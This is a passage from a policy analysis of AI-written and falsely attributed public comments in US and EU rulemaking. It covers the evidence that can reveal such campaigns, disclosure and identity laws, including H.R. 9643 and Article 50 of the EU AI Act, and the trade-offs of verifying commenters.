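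A high α also does not imply deception. Someone with a real dispute with a bank gains nothing by pretending to have written the complaint unaided. The estimated α was slightly higher for complaints from areas with fewer university graduates (19.9 percent) than for those from areas with more (17.4 percent), and Liang and colleagues suggest that the tools may help people who would otherwise struggle to be heard.

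AI use appeared to level off in these data by 2024, though Liang and colleagues warn that text from newer models may simply be harder to detect. Later studies of other kinds of writing show further growth. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) compares how often 379 typical AI words appeared in abstracts in 2022 and 2025. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release. In the applications Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged 29 percent of the 2025 essays, and 56 percent of applicants had submitted at least one flagged essay, although the programme forbade AI use.

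There is much less evidence about federal rulemaking. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that Pangram classified 131 of the 144 comments in two FCC proceedings as fully human-written and two as fully AI-written. According to the post, Claude wrote it from a researcher's prompts. The comments in both proceedings came mainly from companies and trade groups, so the result provides little evidence about mass comment campaigns.

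A filing from the satellite company Embratel shows why a single label can mislead. Pangram scores overlapping passages separately. The opening sections, on subjects such as foreign ownership, all scored below 5 percent, while most of the later sections on technical rules scored above 50 percent. The institute thinks lawyers wrote the main arguments and used AI for the more routine parts, which would make the filing AI-assisted.

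### Times, addresses and accounts

Even if a model varies the wording well, the sender of thousands of letters must still send them at some time, from some network and through some account.

Submission times can reveal a schedule, as they did for the supporting letters about 401(k) plans. Even if about 1,700 people a day had written independently at a steady average rate, the daily totals would typically have differed from 1,700 by about 40. Totals from a genuine appeal vary much more. Nearly equal totals therefore suggest that someone sent the letters in batches. The absence of a pattern is weaker evidence, since a program can wait a random time between submissions, as Weiss's did in 2019.

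Network addresses can show that many contributions came through one connection, as in New Mexico, but an advocacy group's website or a shared office can produce the same pattern. Operators can also hide the common source by routing each contribution through a different home connection.

Account records are the most useful because they can lead to someone who has to answer questions. The FCC's upload records led reporters to Media Bridge in 2019, which analysing the letters' wording could not have done. An organisation that files under its own name also has a reputation to lose. In a reply to *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), Marcum and Haddad's first post about the inflated comment totals, one reader reported checking every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to contain more than 99 comments, and finding inflated numbers only in those from organisations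 that were not legitimate.

These records help only if the agency keeps them and somebody can inspect them. Visitors to a docket usually see a name, a date and the comment's text. GAO notes that Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments.

### Which evidence answers which question

AI authorship, missing consent and hidden payment can occur separately, so each needs its own proof.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that cannot |
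|---|---|---|
| Did a model write the text? | The sender's drafts or software records, an admission, or a good classifier on long, plain prose | Identical wording, submission times |
| Did the named person agree? | The person's own answer, a date of death, consent records | A classifier's score |
| Is one operator behind several names? | Upload accounts, shared addresses, the same unusual habits | Shared arguments |
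| Who paid? | Contracts, invoices, witnesses | Any analysis of the text |

Testing whether AI wrote a message does not establish whether the named sender approved it. A person may well have written the five templates used for the 12,000 401(k) letters. A classifier might then have labelled all the letters human-written, and the agency might have concluded that they were genuine, although at least two carried the names of people who were already dead. Conversely, AI worded the South Coast emails, but residents could have read and approved them.

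Any agency can write to commenters whose contact details it has, but contracts and invoices usually come out only through a legal investigation, as in New York, or when an insider talks, as in the Portland case. A classifier needs nobody's cooperation and gives a result in seconds, but an agency that could run only one check would learn more by asking a random sample of commenters whether they had agreed to the comments in their names. This is because a stolen name misleads the agency whether a person or an AI wrote the letter, while an AI-written letter may express exactly what its sender thinks.

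## Disclosure and identity rules

Without any new law, an agency can ask commenters whether they agreed to the comments in their names, but asking takes staff time. Legislators and advisory bodies have mostly preferred labels on comments, tests on the comment form, or duties to disclose AI use. Few of these rules apply to the person who pays for a campaign.

### The 2021 recommendation to federal agencies

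ACUS adopted its recommendation in June 2021, a month after New York's attorney general reported on the net neutrality comments. The recommendation is not binding, and agencies may adapt it. It advises the General Services Administration to give all agencies a common tool for grouping duplicate mass comments. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, reported in 2024 that one agency had used such a tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones.

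The recommendation also invites organisers to file one comment with many signatures. Regulations.gov had a question that served the same purpose, but it let anyone claim to represent 999,999 people. Its misuse shows that somebody has to check the signatures.

Agencies should flag comments they identify as computer-generated, or display them separately, and should say in the final rule if they relied on any. The Administrative Procedure Act invites comments from "interested persons", and ACUS noted, without settling the question, that a program may not be one.

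The most useful part is the advice that agencies should let people report a comment falsely filed in their name, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove the comment or take their name off it. The FCC gave Sarah Reeves no such option in 2017. But people must first learn that the comment exists, and few search federal dockets for their own names. Deleting a false comment may also destroy evidence of who sent it, so it is safer to remove the name from the public copy and keep the original.

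Adoption has been patchy. Five years later the Treasury refused GAO's advice that the IRS write a policy on mass comments.

On 26 October 2026 ACUS asked for views on how agencies process comments, with a deadline of 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). The request is part of a larger project, described in Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), on how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI. The description does not mention false names or hidden sponsors, though the work on receiving comments could cover them. ACUS members will probably not vote on any new recommendation before December 2027.

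### The closure of the bulk-filing tool

In 2021, Regulations.gov had an interface that let outside software file comments directly. A supporter could write a comment on an advocacy group's website, which passed it to the docket. ACUS noted that this helped agencies manage comments from "identifiable entities" that sent large volumes. GSA disabled the interface in August 2025, according to Harvard EELP's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). In *No Comment*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Skerry objected that disabling it gave corporations an advantage, because their lobbyists know Regulations.gov well and most people have probably never heard of it.

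*Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available* (Frontanes, 2026) describes the replacement workflow in EveryAction, a program that advocacy groups use. The supporter clicks a button to copy a prewritten comment, follows a link to the docket, and pastes and submits the text.

Each supporter now has to visit the government's site, which makes it harder to file comments from a bought list of names. But the agency no longer receives the batch from the organiser's account, the kind of record that led reporters to Media Bridge. The closure also did not stop 12,000 suspect letters about 401(k) plans from reaching the Labor Department about nine months later. Their sender either got past the site's checks or used another route, such as email.

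### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9643 in July 2026. The bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to determine, where practicable, whether each one was a mass comment, and label those that were. The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days, and each agency would adopt a policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year. GAO would report within two years on how common computer-generated comments are and how to recognise them.

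The bill places no duty on people who submit comments, so a commenter would not have to disclose AI use and a consultant would not have to name the client.

The test would also check only whether a human submits the comment, so someone could paste in a chatbot's letter or type a stranger's name and still pass. Higgins complained of "false profiles", but the bill has no equivalent of ACUS's advice on falsely attributed comments. If a consultant filed another letter in Sarah Reeves's name by hand, the agency could publish it as hers and still comply fully with the bill.

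The bill's phrase "to the greatest extent possible" sets no upper limit, and the bill leaves its interpretation to the budget office's guidance. The office could require the picture puzzle that Regulations.gov already uses, or it could require proof of identity, which would affect the public very differently.

A second difficulty is the definition of a mass comment, which covers a large volume of "identical, or substantively identical" comments that different people submit as part of an organised effort. The 401(k) letters would qualify, since they followed five templates. Letters that a language model has worded separately are harder to classify. If "substantively identical" refers to the argument, ten thousand differently worded letters making one point could qualify, but staff would also have to show that somebody had organised them, which a shared argument cannot prove. If the phrase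 refers to the text, as agencies would be inclined to assume given the software they own, the reworded letters would get no label, so a more expensive and less honest campaign could avoid the label that honest form letters would carry.

The label would have a limited effect because the bill would not change how agencies consider mass comments. But journalists who count comments would see which ones came from campaigns.

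As introduced, H.R. 9643 would have let an agency post a single copy of a mass comment with the number of submissions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which committee chair James Comer offered before the committee voted, drops that option. ACUS had suggested something similar to make dockets easier to read, but publishing every copy helps people find fraud. Bloomberg's reporters found dead people's names on letters sent to the Labor Department, which they could not have done if the department had posted only five letters and five totals.

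#### The bill's history and status

Higgins's bill is nearly word for word the same as an earlier bill, H.R. 7528, as it appears in the House Oversight Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024). Several Democrats voted for the earlier bill in March 2024 (House Oversight Committee roll call, 2024). The House passed it by voice vote that May, using a procedure meant for bills with broad support (CongressDocket, 2024). A Senate committee approved a rewritten version in November. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 17 December and lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

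The committee approved an amended version of the new bill on 22 July 2026 by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Legis1 reports that every Republican who voted was in favour and every Democrat against. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said he had changed the language to meet the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". Democrats had accepted nearly the same text two years earlier, so the wording does not explain their opposition. The closure of the bulk-filing tool may have made them less willing to trust the administration with a broad power to verify commenters.

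LegiScan lists the committee vote as the bill's latest action. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill had been signed on the day of the committee vote, agencies would have had until January 2028 to update their websites.

### California's bot disclosure law

A 2018 California law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California while intending to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

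As passed, though, the law covers only deception meant to encourage a purchase or sale or "to influence a vote in an election". A comment to a regulator does neither. The South Coast air board's members did vote, but on a rule, not in an election.

The definition of a bot would exclude most of the cases anyway. It covers an automated account whose posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". That would include TomWikiAssist, but not a consultant who reads and sends each AI-written letter or a resident who approves one. The law has no penalty of its own, but state prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's general law against unfair business practices.

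SB 1159, the state's 2026 law on AI in public comment, partly fills the gap, but neither law requires a real participant to disclose who paid.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets a broader disclosure rule. Companies that supply text generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text and publishes it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that use.

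The second duty has a large exception. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore have a model draft a report on a council meeting, check it and publish it as its own without a label. This is sensible, because readers know who is responsible for mistakes. But a trade association can use the same exception for an AI-written article about packaging rules. An employee could review the article in perhaps twenty minutes, and the association would probably have had it reviewed anyway.

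The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the duty, so a private citizen who sends a regulator a letter written by a chatbot does not have to disclose that. The Act's wording leaves room for a consultant to argue that a consultation comment informs the officials it is addressed to and not the public, even if the agency later posts it.

The marking duty could help more, since it applies to whoever supplies the model, whatever the user intends. A detectable mark would give an agency better evidence of AI wording than a classifier can. But heavy rewording can remove such marks, and people who run freely available models on their own computers may be able to turn them off. The mark would also appear on the fisherman's translated letter, unless translation falls under the Act's exemption for tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially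 change what the user wrote, which is unclear.

Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 at the latest to add the marks, but it did not propose delaying the duty on publishers. National authorities enforce the article, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

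### Lobbying disclosure and identity fraud

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act requires paid lobbyists who meet certain thresholds to register and to report their clients, issues and income every quarter. But it does not count responses to *Federal Register* notices that invite public comment as lobbying contacts. A consultant who calls a senior Labor Department official about retirement accounts may therefore have to report the call, but could arrange 12,000 letters to the docket without those letters counting.

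Paying to prompt messages from the public, often called grassroots lobbying, also falls largely outside the Act. A 2007 reform bill included a provision to cover it, but senators removed that provision. State rules differ, and California's lobbying reports revealed that Chevron paid the Bay Area Council but not what the payment was for.

Identity fraud law protects people whose names are misused. New York relied on state law in its settlements with the lead generators. California makes it a misdemeanour to impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, threaten or defraud someone. That could cover a comment filed under a stolen name, though a prosecutor would have to prove the purpose. It could not cover the student's 7.7 million comments, because the people named did not exist.

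Federal law is harder to apply. One statute punishes the unauthorised use of another person's identifying details, but only in connection with some other federal crime or state felony. The closest fit for that other crime is knowingly making a false statement to the government, but the statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision. The FCC said publicly that commenters' names had made no difference to its decision on net neutrality. If an agency takes this position to protect its rule in court, anyone charged with forging comments can argue that the false names were not material.

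| Rule | Whom it binds | What it brings to light | Who enforces it | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACUS recommendation | Federal agencies, if they choose | Comments that an agency knows are computer-generated or falsely attributed | Nobody | None |
| H.R. 9643 (not law) | Federal agencies | Mass comments and agencies' policies | No specific enforcer | None specified |
| California bot law | People who use bots to sell things or win votes | That the account is a bot | State and local prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation |
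| Article 50, EU AI Act | AI suppliers and professional users | AI authorship, unless someone takes editorial responsibility | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Paid lobbyists | Clients, issues and income, but not docket comments | Federal prosecutors | Up to $200,000, or prison for corrupt breaches |
| Wikipedia's paid-editing rule | Paid editors | Employer, client and affiliation | Mostly volunteers | Usually a blocked account |

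Every rule in the table that requires someone to name a client either exempts comments on federal rules or is a website's own policy. The IETF's proposals concern AI use and would not require participants to name their clients.

Congress or an agency could close this gap by requiring anyone paid to gather comments to file through a registered account, name the client and keep proof of each person's consent. The three lead generators that settled in 2021 had to reform their campaigns, but only because New York had caught them. A general requirement would not apply to citizens who write on their own, with or without a chatbot. The Supreme Court upheld a disclosure law for paid lobbyists in 1954 but read it as covering only direct contact with Congress, so a rule on grassroots campaigns would face a legal challenge. A dishonest vendor could also ignore the registered account and file through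 the ordinary form, so the requirement would work only if that form had some check of its own.

### Four ways to check a commenter

The mildest check is a CAPTCHA, such as the reCAPTCHA test on Regulations.gov. ACUS distinguishes this from software that verifies commenters' identities. The version in use in 2024 asks visitors to tick a box and sometimes to pick out pictures of objects such as traffic lights. It would have stopped Weiss's program in 2019 but is a weaker barrier now. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2024 that their software solved all the picture puzzles, and commercial services charge a few dollars per thousand to solve them. At $3 per thousand, getting 20,000 comments past the test would cost $60.

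A confirmation email proves slightly more. The agency sends a link to the address on the comment and accepts the comment only after someone clicks the link. In 2017 this would have blocked the 7,513 net neutrality comments from example@example.com. The people whose details LCX copied from a data breach would also have received messages about letters they never wrote, and some would have complained before the FCC voted. But anyone can register a web domain for about $10 and create as many addresses on it as they like. The sender of the 401(k) letters could have submitted Danna Oderman's name with a new address and clicked the link.

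Verified identity ties the comment to official records. Login.gov, the account system that many US agencies use, can ask for a photo of an identity document, a Social Security number and a phone number. Requiring this verification would stop nearly all invented commenters and most uses of stolen names, though not by criminals who also hold the victims' documents. It would also give the government a list of people who oppose its proposals.

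*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain et al., 2024) describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential. The applicant's phone then stores a secret number that the issuer never sees.

When the holder comments on a docket, the phone computes a tag:

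tag = H(secret, docket)

H is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from the tag to the secret. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the tag comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. If the same person comments again on that docket, the tag is the same, so the agency can tell that both comments have one author. The tag is different on another docket, so nobody can use it to follow the person from one rulemaking to the next. People may comment twice, so the agency need not reject the second comment, but it can avoid counting the person as two supporters.

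This works only if each person has one credential. If five issuers each give the same person a credential, that person can appear as five people. Holders can also lend or sell credentials, and the tag conceals who did so.

| Tactic | CAPTCHA | Confirmation email | Verified identity | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program files thousands of comments under invented names | Adds a small cost | Adds a small cost | Mostly stops it | Mostly stops it |
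| Someone uses a real person's name | No effect | Stops it only if the sender gives the victim's own address | Mostly stops it | No effect, unless the credential also proves a name |
| One person runs several accounts | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Stops it, if there is one credential per person |
| A paid person submits AI-written text under their own name | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

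A personhood credential suits Wikipedia better than the other checks, because editors there need to know that accounts belong to different people but do not need their names. It would not keep agents out, though, because a person could lend a credential to an agent, as Bryan Jacobs could have done with TomWikiAssist.

### The paid person with a chatbot's letter

Suppose a consultant recruits 500 people online, pays each of them $5, and sends each a different model-written comment on a hospital staffing rule to submit. The recruits solve the CAPTCHA, click the link in their email, show their driving licences and present their personhood credentials. Every comment passes all four checks because each comes from a real person using their own name. The agency still does not know that a model wrote the comments, that the recruits may have no opinion on staffing, or that a hospital chain paid for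 everything.

The checks would still raise the price of a campaign. At $5 for each real person, Broadband for America's 8.5 million comments would have cost $42.5 million instead of $4.2 million, and millions of people could have told a reporter about it. At the same price, 20,000 emails to an air quality board would cost $100,000, which a gas company might consider worthwhile. Credentialing five reviewers in an IETF working group would cost almost nothing. The manufacturer's main expense would be finding five people who could keep quiet, and they wouldn't need to know anything about routers, because a model could write under their names.

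Identity checks therefore work best against campaigns that need many participants. They protect standards groups and Wikipedia articles much less, because a few convincing participants may be enough to influence them.

### What verification costs honest participants

Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments, and some of the most valuable ones depend on that. A refinery worker who knows that a safety valve often sticks can tell the regulator without revealing their name to the employer, who can also read the docket. An agency could verify names and keep them from the public, but the government would still have them. If commenters had to verify their identity, undocumented immigrants would have had to give the government their names and documents to object to their exclusion under the 2026 census proposal.

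The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The case concerned elections, but someone would probably cite it against an agency that refused unsigned comments. A personhood credential would reduce the conflict between verifying commenters and protecting their anonymity, but only if they trusted the issuer and believed they would stay anonymous. A refinery worker with a lot to lose might not trust the issuer or believe that promise.

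People with limited English face a different problem, which comes more from labels than from identity checks. Both ACUS and H.R. 9643 define a computer-generated comment by where its substance came from, so the fisherman's translated letter should not receive the label. But an agency's software would examine only the wording. If it flagged his letter and staff displayed it separately, he would lose readers because he used a translator. In *Don’t Believe the Hype*, written for Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) sensibly opposes any ban on people using AI to write or edit their comments, but wants agencies to have the technology to identify fraudulent ones. No technology can identify fraud from the wording alone, and Skerry weakens her example by describing all the South Coast emails as AI-generated, which nobody has proved.

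Millions of American adults have no current photo identity document, and they are disproportionately poor, old or disabled. People abroad may also comment on US rules, and many have no Social Security number. Picture puzzles exclude some blind people, and the audio alternative is hard to follow in a second language. Some credential schemes scan the body instead of checking documents. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans irises, and regulators in Spain and Kenya have at times halted it over privacy concerns.

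How much these losses matter depends on the docket. If an identity check deterred one honest commenter in ten, an agency that would otherwise receive 40,000 comments, most of them form letters, would probably still hear every argument. But half of the tax proposals that GAO sampled received 11 comments or fewer. Fraud is unlikely on dockets that small, and the one missing comment might be the only one from somebody who has to fill in the tax form.

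An agency could therefore use a CAPTCHA and a confirmation email on every docket, let people without email comment by post, and contact a random sample of commenters when the number of comments jumps. It could leave proof of identity optional, for people who want staff to rely on their experience. A nurse with twenty years on a ward could show that she exists and holds a licence, even if nobody could tell whether she wrote her comment. But staff who are short of time would probably read the unverified comments last, including the refinery worker's.
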